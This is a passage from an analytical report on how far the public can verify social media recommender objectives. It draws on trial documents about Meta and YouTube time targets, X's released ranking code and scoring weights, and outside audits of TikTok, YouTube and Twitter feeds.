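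Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises Merrill and Oremus's article for focusing on anger, since Facebook had raised the weight of all five new reactions. The article's figures partly support this criticism. Users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for an ordinary like. With each reaction worth five points and each like worth one, anger contributed about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. The weight could still matter a great deal for posts that made many people angry.

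### Time targets in the social media trials

More documents have since come out in American courts, where thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their apps to addict young people. The first case to reach a verdict was a young woman's suit against all four companies in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which took place in February and March 2026.

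Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, challenged Zuckerberg's 2024 statement to Congress that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising time spent. According to *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial*, Lanier produced emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg replied that Meta used to have such goals but had since dropped them. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*, report that he said the company now focuses on utility, and that people use something more if it is valuable to them.

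The old emails cannot show that a statement about Meta's practice in 2024 was false. A document from 2022 is more relevant. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes a list of "milestones" in which average daily time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Lanier also showed a document in which Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, said his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg answered that milestones are not goals but "something we expect to see" if the company does good work, and that time spent was a way to measure progress against competitors.

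That distinction is real, since a company can forecast a number without rewarding anyone for reaching it, but Mosseri himself used the word "goal". The reported documents don't show whether Instagram's staff approved changes to the feed because they raised time spent, which would be the best test. The experiments by Instagram's engineers described earlier partly support Zuckerberg, because the company launched one term even though it slightly reduced time in the feed. But it approved several others because they raised the number of sessions, so Meta could have dropped its time targets and still be trying to make people open the app more often.

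Meta's statement to Congress therefore looks incomplete, because Meta denied setting a particular goal but did not name the launch metrics it used. Whether the statement was also false depends on what counts as a goal.

YouTube faced similar questions about a target it set in 2013, to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* that the executive, Cristos Goodrow, defended the figure as a measure of value to users. Goodrow told the court that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" (Dawn) and that the company would regard relentless scrolling as a failure (Channels TV, 2026).

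YouTube has itself published that it began using watch time in 2012, so the trial mainly drew attention to a company-wide target and its deadline. YouTube now describes its aim as long-term viewer satisfaction, which is too general to test against this evidence. The target expired in 2016, so it shows that more viewing time was once a business goal but not which launch metric YouTube uses now.

The trials have revealed less about TikTok and Snap because both have repeatedly settled. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Snap settled another Los Angeles case in November, in the week scheduled for opening statements, and that TikTok had settled weeks earlier, both on confidential terms. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner, told Bansal that a trial would have given the public thousands of Snap's documents. This is a critic's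 prediction, and companies can also have ordinary reasons to avoid a jury. *One of Meta’s big legal reckonings just ended in a settlement* (2026) reports that, after settling a school district's case in May, Snap said only that it was pleased to resolve the matter "in an amicable manner", and TikTok did not immediately comment.

### What the courts decided

None of the reported outcomes establishes whether a platform described its recommender truthfully. The Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) says the case concerned failure to warn users of the risks. Meta is appealing. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March after the state argued that the company had harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. The judge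 added $567 million in August, according to *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (ABC News, 2026).

A trial in Oakland could have come closer, because the states suing Meta accused it of deceiving the public. Courthouse News reported, though, that the judge said at an earlier hearing that she did not know which specific statements the states considered false. She later let the deception claims go to trial. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add protections for teenagers, which ended the trial in its second week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg had been expected to testify.

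In a filing quoted by MLex (2025), the states accused Meta of publishing one measure of how common harmful experiences were while suppressing an internal survey that gave a different picture. If true, this would mean that Meta's figures misled people about harm, but it would not reveal what the feed's ranking rewards. Meta said it strongly disagreed with the states' allegations and that the evidence would show its commitment to supporting young people (Claims Journal, *Meta Loses Bid to Dismiss States’ Claims That Facebook, Instagram Addict Children*, 2026).

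### How far to trust the internal documents

Employees wrote these documents for one another, so they are better evidence of a company's aims than a page written for users. But the people who disclosed them selected them for their own purposes. The TikTok employee who leaked "Algo 101" was worried about videos that might encourage self-harm. Lanier wanted to prove that Meta pursued viewing time, so he had no reason to show the jury any memo about Meta rejecting a feature even though it increased time spent.

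A trial partly corrects for this because the other side can answer. In Oakland, according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, the states pointed out that one in five teenagers in an internal survey felt worse after using Meta's apps. Meta's lawyers replied that 41% in the same survey felt positively. A leak usually involves no such exchange, and readers may depend on a journalist's summary. The Times did not publish "Algo 101", so outsiders cannot check whether it contains qualifications the article left out. Gizmodo has published several of Facebook's ranking documents, which makes them easier to check.

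Documents can also be out of date by the time they become public. By the time the public learned in 2021 that an angry reaction had been worth five likes, the reaction had been worth nothing for about a year. The emails about Instagram's early growth were more than ten years old when the jury saw them. Documents this old can show that a past description left something out, but they are weak evidence about a description published today.

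A stated target also does not always match what the software does. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook tried to demote harmful posts by cutting their scores in half. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high could stay at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score, while staff believed they had demoted it.

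## What released source code shows

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender's source code, though the DSA did not require it to. Code can disclose more than a help page if it includes the numerical weights used in the scoring formula, but X can keep those weights in a separate settings system. The 2023 release came with a list of scoring weights, the 2025 version had every weight set to zero, and a full table of weights was added to a separate repository in August 2026. Outsiders cannot confirm that X uses the published figures.

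### The 2023 release

Twitter published the code on 31 March 2023. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The political scientist Solomon Messing soon found that Twitter's released code lacked the models' inputs, parameters and training data, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who later audited the code. The main code also lacked the scoring weights, which Messing took from a README, an explanatory file in a companion repository. In that file, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the original post then interacted with it. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, lists the weights as 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

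These figures revealed far more about the objective than a statement like "we consider likes and replies" would have. They showed that Twitter gave a lot of weight to conversation, above all when the post's author joined in. But the file described the ranking without controlling it. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that Twitter had changed the published weights once since the release. That edit could mean that Twitter had changed its ranking, or only that it had corrected the description.

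The public paid more attention to some labels in the code, including one that marked authors as Republicans and another that marked posts by Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that people fixated on the first, "author_is_republican", although the code did not show how the company used it. Twitter soon deleted these labels from the public code. There is no evidence that this changed the ranking, and little reason to expect that it would, since Twitter seems to have used the labels for measurement rather than scoring.

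What a platform measures can still affect what it optimises. In the analysis published by CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Messing pointed out that Twitter had a set of metrics about Musk's own experience of the site. It fed them into its experimentation platform, which the company had used, at least in the past, to decide whether to launch changes. This is the closest any of X's releases has come to revealing a launch metric. It does not prove that the company ever dropped a change because it hurt Musk's metrics, and deleting the code from public view would not have stopped the company from collecting them.

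Musk also said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the repository. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, and the public code did not change for the more than two years between them. Hutchinson (2026) slightly overstates the problem in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* by writing that X never updated the code.

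### Auditing 615,000 lines of code

Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, examines the September 2025 version of X's code, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, because reading all the code would have been impractical and would still have missed the settings that X keeps elsewhere. They used X's public statements only to choose what to inspect, and checked every claim against the code.

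At each step they also checked whether the code was reachable, that is, whether the pipeline serving the timeline calls it. X had left much old code in place when it rebuilt the feed. That code refers to 36 settings that the 2025 release does not define, including the switches for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who skipped the check could have reported that X was suppressing its competitors, based on code that no longer ran. Messing had a similar problem in 2023 with a label apparently meant for crisis misinformation. As far as he could tell, it belonged to Twitter's live audio product, not the main feed.

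Bekavac and Mayer sorted the reachable components into four classes:

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but X sets the numbers elsewhere | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model |
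| IV: opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

To show how the classes work, they traced one reply, by a paying user with a blue checkmark, on its way to a viewer who does not follow that user.

1. X's software finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Outside settings determine which sources run (Class II), and several of them query external indexes (Class III).
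2. Filters drop posts that are more than 48 hours old, duplicated or already seen. The rules and the time limit are all in the code (Class I).
3. The system fetches information about the reply, including the author's paid status, a score for how well it matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from outside services (Class III).
4. An external model called Navi predicts the chances of 15 actions (Class III). The system adds these up using weights that the release does not contain (Class II). It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply.
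5. If X has enabled them, four more filters remove posts that Grok has marked as gore, adult content, spam or violent. The filters are visible, but the reasons for Grok's verdicts are not.
6. The system combines the ranked posts with advertisements and about twenty other modules at fixed positions (Class I). One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

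The two reductions leave the reply with 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its original score. Other things being equal, the reply would need a starting score about 1.8 times that of an original post from a followed account to rank level with it. These figures may not reflect what X favours in practice, because 0.75 is only the value in the public code and X can replace it while the system is running.

In this example, the steps that outsiders can fully inspect mostly handle routine tasks, such as removing old posts and placing modules. The steps that decide whether a viewer sees this reply rather than another depend on models and numbers that X withheld.

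### Thirteen gaps and thirty zeros

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something the release does not contain. They call these dead-ends:

| Kind of gap | What is missing | What outsiders therefore cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Navi; Phoenix, an alternative model that was switched off by default | How the system predicts users' reactions |
| Scores for users and posts | The services that match posts to interests; the settings and data behind reputation scores | How much similarity and reputation matter |
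| Grok | The prompts and model; the definitions of its labels; the identities of its topic categories | Why a post gets a label |
| Lists and products | The table of evergreen posts; the index of evergreen videos; the source of the non-blue verification badges; the video product | Who or what gets special treatment, and by what criteria |
| Settings | The values of the scoring weights; the on/off switches | Which actions the feed rewards, and which components run at all |

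The actual values of the weights are the most important omission for understanding what the system optimises. The code has 30 weights, all set to 0.0 by default. X cannot be using these values, because every post would then score zero and the ranking would be meaningless. The zeros are placeholders that X's settings system overwrites.

The code limits the values each weight can take, but these limits reveal very little. The weight for reporting a post can only be zero or negative, and five weights for the time a user spends on a post can only be zero or positive. But 22 of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so their limits do not show whether the action moves a post up or down.

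The 2025 release showed which actions X predicted but not how it weighted them. On the weights, hundreds of thousands of lines of code were hardly more informative than Meta's system cards, which also list predictions without weights. The code was much more informative about mechanisms that a company might prefer not to mention on a help page, such as the reduction for replies.

Bekavac and Mayer accept that trade secrecy and the risk of manipulation could justify some of the omissions, but outsiders cannot tell from the release whether either reason applies to a particular one.

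### Labels from a language model

In 2023, Twitter's abuse classifiers were ordinary machine-learning models whose structure was visible. The company withheld the trained weights and the data, but a researcher who later obtained them could have studied what the models counted as abuse. By 2025 X had added Grok, which gives each post 13 labels or scores when the feature is on, covering such things as spam, "slop", low quality and political inclination. The filters and the ranking model use these labels and scores, as does one of the factors that adjust a post's ranking score.

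The release does not define any of these terms. A reader can see that the system removes posts Grok labels as spam, but not what instructions Grok receives about spam or how often its labels are wrong. Publishing the prompts and the model would help, but it would not make the decisions fully repeatable, because a language model can give a different answer when rerun on the same post. X stores one answer per post, so an auditor would need those stored answers too.

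The political label resembles the 2023 party labels but applies to posts rather than authors. A comment in the code states that it is "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that uses it. But the software can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer was served, if X turns the logging on. The release does not show who uses the logs. If X used these counts in the experiments it runs to evaluate changes, they could influence the ranking without appearing in the scoring formula.

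### What became of the boost for paying users

The 2023 code favoured people who paid for a blue checkmark. It multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who did not. The code usually showed a post to strangers only if someone in their network had liked it or followed its author, but it exempted paying users from this rule. In July 2023 the public code also had smaller boosts, of 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

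By 2025 these boosts had disappeared or survived only in code that the feed no longer called. But the audit doesn't show that X had stopped selling reach, because the author's paid status is still an input to the ranking model. If paying users' posts tend to get more replies, for instance because X promoted them for years, the model could learn to predict more replies for them and so rank them higher. It could equally have learned the opposite. Bekavac and Mayer suggest settling this by scoring the same posts twice, once with the paid status switched on and once with it off.

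Paid status also appears in an older recommendation service, which places blue-checkmark users first by default. The service is still in the code, and the released software for push notifications still calls it. The timeline code also includes a category for "promoted creator" posts, but nothing supplies it with posts.

X's code reveals less about the company's intentions now that a model input has replaced the visible multiplier. Someone at X chose the multiplier of 4 and wrote it into the code, but a model may learn an advantage that nobody chose and that would not appear in the code. helloai, a newsletter that examined X's newer repository in 2026, found no published boost for verified or paying authors and could not tell whether the model had learned one.

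### The 2026 repository

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the code of X's new algorithm within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land (2026)). The code appeared on 20 January in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new code because they had already begun their work and X's help pages still referred to the old repository.

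The new system is much simpler. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, now the main model, is based on Grok's design. It finds posts from other accounts and predicts how the user will react to each candidate. "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", X wrote in the README. The January release contained mainly a demonstration version of the model and did not include the working weights. Researchers told Engadget that the release did not provide the kind of transparency they could use (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

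X did not keep to the four-week schedule. Four updates were due by 15 May, but a copy of the repository made after an update that day has only three commits (sets of code changes), including the original release. The May update came with notes, as Musk had promised, and with software for running the whole prediction process on a computer outside X.

A far larger release followed on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) describes the filtering code, a configuration file with working weights, and the software that X uses to train and run Phoenix. The main weights are below; the one for viewing time comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code.

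| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| One second spent on the post | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Repost | 1 | 2 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reply, quotation or sending by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 40 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
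| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

The 2025 release lacked a dated table like this one, which can be compared with the 2023 list. A reply was worth 27 likes in the 2023 list and is worth 10 in this one. The comparison is rough, since a different model now makes the predictions and X may define the actions differently. The value of a reply is also higher for some posts. When the viewer and the person who wrote an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight on a reply, which brings it to 20, or 40 likes.

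The weights in the table apply to the viewer's predicted reactions, not to the likes or reports a post has already received. X's developers added this explanation to the code on 14 August, after many readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. The developers also said that the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on average predicted reports take away less than half as much from a score as predicted likes add (468 ÷ 1,000 = 0.468). As in the earlier two-video example, sorting the factors by weight would give the wrong order of importance. Outsiders would need the average prediction for every action to work out the right order.

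X adjusts the scores after calculating the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep at least 25%. X also multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. It can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed. X then spreads out similar posts, and may reorder posts again so that advertisements appear only beside suitable content.

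The August release therefore discloses two of the four levels of objective, the prediction targets and the scoring weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through the repository in detail and describes no launch metric. It uses the bonus for mutual follows as an example of how X adjusts the feed. X now gives a lot of credit for conversation between people who follow each other, but the paper gives no test result that would explain why the company chose 15 rather than 5.

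The weights also don't reveal which posts will do well. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute on the January release, argues that Musk no longer needs to have his political views written into the code, because it is enough for the model to have learned that anger holds people's attention. The comment doesn't test the model, and the August weights complicate its argument, because some angry reactions, such as muting and blocking, count heavily against a post. But it is right that a neutral-looking formula can favour one kind of post if that kind attracts more replies. The Knight First Amendment Institute made the related point in 2023 that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. X supplied synthetic data and small configurations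 for running the August code. These help outsiders study how the software works, but a model trained on invented data cannot show what Phoenix has learned from real users.

### Whether the published code is the code in use

People can check ordinary open-source software by building it themselves and running their own copy. A feed runs on the company's servers, so they can't check it this way. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* raised this problem within hours. One expected the general code to be genuine, but not the "levers" X can pull while the system is running.

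The audit gives some support to this distinction. The published code is probably mostly real, because inventing hundreds of thousands of plausible lines would take X a lot of work and some of what it published was embarrassing. But X could change a setting with almost no effort and leave no trace in the repository. The August weights are defaults in a configuration file, and Antipov notes that some other values in the file depend on which experimental group a user is in. A published weight could therefore be accurate for most users and wrong for the rest.

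Bekavac and Mayer list several further disclosures that would help:

- the working values of all settings, including those under test
- documentation of Grok's prompts, with its error rate for each label
- a list of which parts of the code actually run
- new versions of the code whenever the live system changes

The August release partly provided the first of these. All four would make X's account more complete, and the last would let researchers date their findings, but they would still be X's statements about itself.

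X's "Under the Hood" tool lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels that X has applied to their accounts and posts and that may have restricted their reach. Since this information comes from the live system, users can compare it with the filtering rules in the released code. The summary does not cover the scoring weights. Comparing real feeds with the published formula is harder, because many sets of weights can produce the same order of posts.

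Someone with access to X's servers could establish whether the live system runs on the published code. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish the entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm this. The August release covers only ranking and filtering, and reports about it do not mention any outside reviewers. Reviewers would need to compare the deployed software with the public version, read the settings for each experimental group, and test the trained model. They would also have to repeat these checks regularly, because the system changes. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes, intended to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

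## Experiments that test explanations against the feed's behaviour

Outsiders can observe what a company's feed delivers, even though they cannot check that the company runs the code it publishes. Researchers have done this without the platforms' help and found that TikTok gave users false reasons for its recommendations. Inferring what a system optimises from its feed is much harder, because systems with different objectives can produce feeds that look the same.

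### How outsiders test a feed

Many researchers use automated test accounts, known as sock puppets. A program opens the app, watches or skips videos, presses buttons and records what the platform recommends next. A second account usually behaves the same way except in one respect, such as never liking anything. Even identical accounts receive somewhat different feeds, so researchers also have to measure this variation. They know everything a test account has done, but these accounts don't behave like most real users, few of whom watch 250 videos in a row without searching, commenting or changing their minds.

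Researchers can study more natural behaviour by asking people to donate their data. Under the GDPR, users can request their own viewing records from a platform and pass them on. But nobody controlled what these users did, so it is hard to tell which of their actions changed the feed.

Experiments on real users have some of the advantages of both. Researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a control, or show the same people posts from two feeds in random order and ask what they think of each.

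### False reasons on TikTok

In December 2022 TikTok began adding a question-mark icon to its feed that tells users why they are seeing a video (Dazed). In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used test accounts to collect many of these explanations and compared them with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, but that account had never commented on anything, so the explanation was false however loosely TikTok defines "similar".

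TikTok also always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may well be true, but they are equally true of many videos TikTok did not show.

This kind of test can prove an explanation false but not true. Suppose an account has liked several cooking videos and TikTok explains another with "You liked similar videos". The statement is correct, but TikTok may have chosen the video because it expected a long viewing time. The false explanations in the audit published in May 2024 suggest that the text does not come from a record of how the system ranked the video. They don't show that TikTok's general description of its recommender is wrong, and TikTok may have corrected the tool since then.

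### Which actions shape a TikTok feed

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used records donated by 347 TikTok users. They analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 users who had seen at least that many. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end.

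A little over half of the videos met at least one condition. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still did, which shows how often matches occur by chance. They concluded that TikTok used people's known interests for 30% to 50% of its recommendations. Five bots that acted at random in December 2022 and January 2023 had a rate of 31% before any correction for chance matches.

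Vombatkere and colleagues then compared the users with the most and least personalised feeds. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. The first group's feeds had 30% of their videos from creators the users followed, compared with 2% for the second. The groups differed less in how much of each video they watched, at 93% against 84%. The researchers concluded that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation.

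This conclusion is weaker than it looks because likes and follows were also part of the definition of a personalised video. Someone who likes 14% of videos has about seven liked videos among the last 50, while someone who likes 3% has one or two. The first person's next video is therefore more likely to share a hashtag with a liked one, and so to count as personalised, even if TikTok ignores likes.

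*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), which reported an earlier test with bots, also found that following had the strongest effect. But *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), which repeated this kind of experiment in January and February 2025, found that watching a video had the strongest effect, and that the effect grew if the bot watched for longer or more than once. The bots in the 2025 experiment worked in pairs, and each went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.

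TikTok had clearly changed, but the experiment by Mosnar and colleagues could not show whether its ranking objective had changed, for instance to give more weight to viewing time. When they requested their bots' data from TikTok, they found that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary accounts. They also got completely different findings when they measured personalisation in another way.

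Even knowing which user action affects the feed most would not reveal the scoring weights. Suppose TikTok ranked videos only by expected viewing time and gave likes no weight. After a user liked several cooking videos, the model might raise its estimate for the next one from 10 seconds to 25, which would put it above a dance video with an estimate of 15. The likes would have changed the feed a great deal because they helped the model predict viewing time.

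### Whether the feedback buttons work

Platforms tell users that they can influence their recommendations by pressing buttons such as "Not interested". *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers and data on about 568 million recommended videos. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined which of four signals the button sent to YouTube. In the control group, it sent nothing.

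The researchers then counted "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one that the user had rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of some pairs, and a machine-learning model was also used. Mozilla reports how many bad recommendations each signal prevented, compared with the control group:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
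| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A YouTube spokesperson replied that the study did not "take into account how our systems actually work" (Bonggolto, in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*). This objection is weak because the study was a randomised test, which can measure a button's effect even if the researchers don't know how the system works. A stronger objection is that, according to Mozilla's notes on the software, the study's extension sent a "Dislike" whenever one of the other three signals was unavailable. If this happened often, the results would make the buttons look more alike than they are.

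Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found a very different result for "Not interested". In August 2022 they had each test account watch 40 videos on one of four topics, such as atheist criticism of religion, and then tried to get rid of the topic. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of these recommendations from the homepage on average and worked better than any other method they tried.

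The gap between 11% and 88% probably comes more from differences between the experiments than from changes at YouTube, since both figures date from about the same period. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else in between. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they liked, and may have kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. The studies also measured different outcomes. Liu and colleagues counted homepage videos from a list of channels on the topic, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one.

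The button can therefore work for a persistent user but do little for most people. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of 300 American users did not know it existed. Even for their test accounts, none of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing. Both sets of figures are more than four years old, and Liu and colleagues warned that YouTube often changes its pages and buttons.

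Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to copy a TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts, so that they could test different behaviour on accounts with the same history. In a first test, they trained an account to receive cooking videos and copied it. Cooking then made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching such videos, 16% for copies that skipped them and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no known interests.

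The researchers then ran five experiments each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. After expressing disinterest in a topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 experiments for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in five for accounts that had used the button.

Northeastern Global News, the university's news service, reports that topics returned within minutes after users stopped pressing the button. But these accounts had also begun to watch every video on the topic to the end. A feed that follows users' interests should respond somewhat to that, though someone trying to avoid gambling videos might reasonably want their earlier use of the button to count for more than a lapse.

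The DSA audits of YouTube included no such measurements. Solarova and colleagues add that a one-off check of the output can't show whether users understand the options or notice any difference.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Many platforms say they want to show people content they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's feed did so. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

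Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants wanted to see the ranked feed's tweets very slightly more than the chronological feed's (0.06), but wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18).

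Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Together, these results count against the claim that the ranking simply gave people what they said they wanted, at least for politics. They don't show which metric Twitter used to decide what to launch. Milli and colleagues assumed it was user retention, since platforms test their feeds for that, and so predicted that the ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Participants did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Perhaps Twitter wasn't selecting for retention, or perhaps anger also brings people back.

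Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with a much larger pool might get a different result.

X has rebuilt its feed since the experiment, so the system it tested no longer exists. The finding about political tweets may still hold, but someone would need to repeat the test to find out.

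### A measurement experiment in China

Chinese researchers have proposed testing algorithms' outputs instead of relying on what companies file. Zhang, Yan and Zhang (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？* ("How can algorithms be governed inside a 'black box'?"), argue that regulators cannot easily verify a filing because they lack a realistic population of users to test the algorithm on and because the company keeps changing it.

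Their own experiment ran from 21 to 26 February 2022, just before the Algorithm Provisions took effect. They opened seven accounts on each of four apps, two for news (which they call J and T) and two for short videos (D and K). On each app, they used five accounts to like, save or comment on items in one category, and two only to browse. They logged in to each account ten times and viewed 30 items each time, for a total of 8,400 items.

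On J, the account interested in military affairs received three military items in its first session and 29 in its ninth. In the last three sessions, items matching the accounts' interests made up more than 90% of the feed on J and D and about 60% on K. T seemed not to respond until the researchers realised that it personalised by phone rather than by account. They had been using several accounts on the same phone.

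J also recommended many strange or sensational stories to accounts that had shown no interest in them. They made up 96 of the 300 items the celebrity-news account received. Zhang, Yan and Zhang take this as a sign that J had a built-in preference for such stories. It might have, but a system that only predicted clicks could produce the same feed if most new users click on sensational stories. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to know how often J's users click on each category of story.

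The experiment didn't test a published description, because the national registry released its first filings six months later. Its figures may also be out of date, because Chinese regulators have campaigned against repetitive recommendations since then. But regulators could use the same method to check specific promises. Zhang, Yan and Zhang suggest using large pools of test accounts to find out whether a feed changes when users switch off personalisation, and what platforms recommend in their modes for teenagers.

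### Whether an objective can be inferred from the feed

A test account can detect the consequences of a false explanation or a button that has little effect, but a change in the objective may make no detectable difference to the posts that an observer happens to see. The table shows five invented posts and two scoring rules. A reply is worth 10 likes in one rule, as in X's list of August 2026, and 27 likes in the other, as in its 2023 list.

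| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score at 10 likes per reply | Score at 27 likes per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| B | 8% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| C | 4% | 0.5% | 0.09 | 0.175 |
| D | 30% | 1% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| E | 5% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.59 |

An observer who sees only posts A, B and C gets the order A, B, C under both rules. Any positive weights would produce this order, because A leads on both actions and C comes last on both. Collecting more posts like these would not help the observer tell the two rules apart.

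Posts D and E are more useful because they involve a trade-off. D leads by 0.25 on likes and E by 0.01 on replies, so E ranks first only if a reply is worth more than 25 likes. If D ranks first, a reply must be worth fewer than 25 likes. Another pair might show that a reply is worth more than eight likes. With enough such pairs, an observer could work out almost exactly how many likes a reply is worth.

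This works only if the observer knows the predictions, which platforms don't publish. Public counts of likes and replies are a poor substitute because they are totals for everyone who saw a post, while the score depends on predictions about one viewer. Outsiders also don't see the posts that weren't selected, and later stages may have reordered those that were. Some researchers don't attempt this. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025), who also studied donated TikTok data, write that reverse-engineering the algorithm is not their goal.

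The DSA may eventually make the task easier, because it gives approved researchers access to platforms' non-public data. The most useful data would be the predictions for every candidate post, including those the user never saw, and the order of the posts after each stage. A platform could also randomly vary the weight on replies between groups of users and let researchers compare the feeds. Platforms already run similar experiments for themselves.

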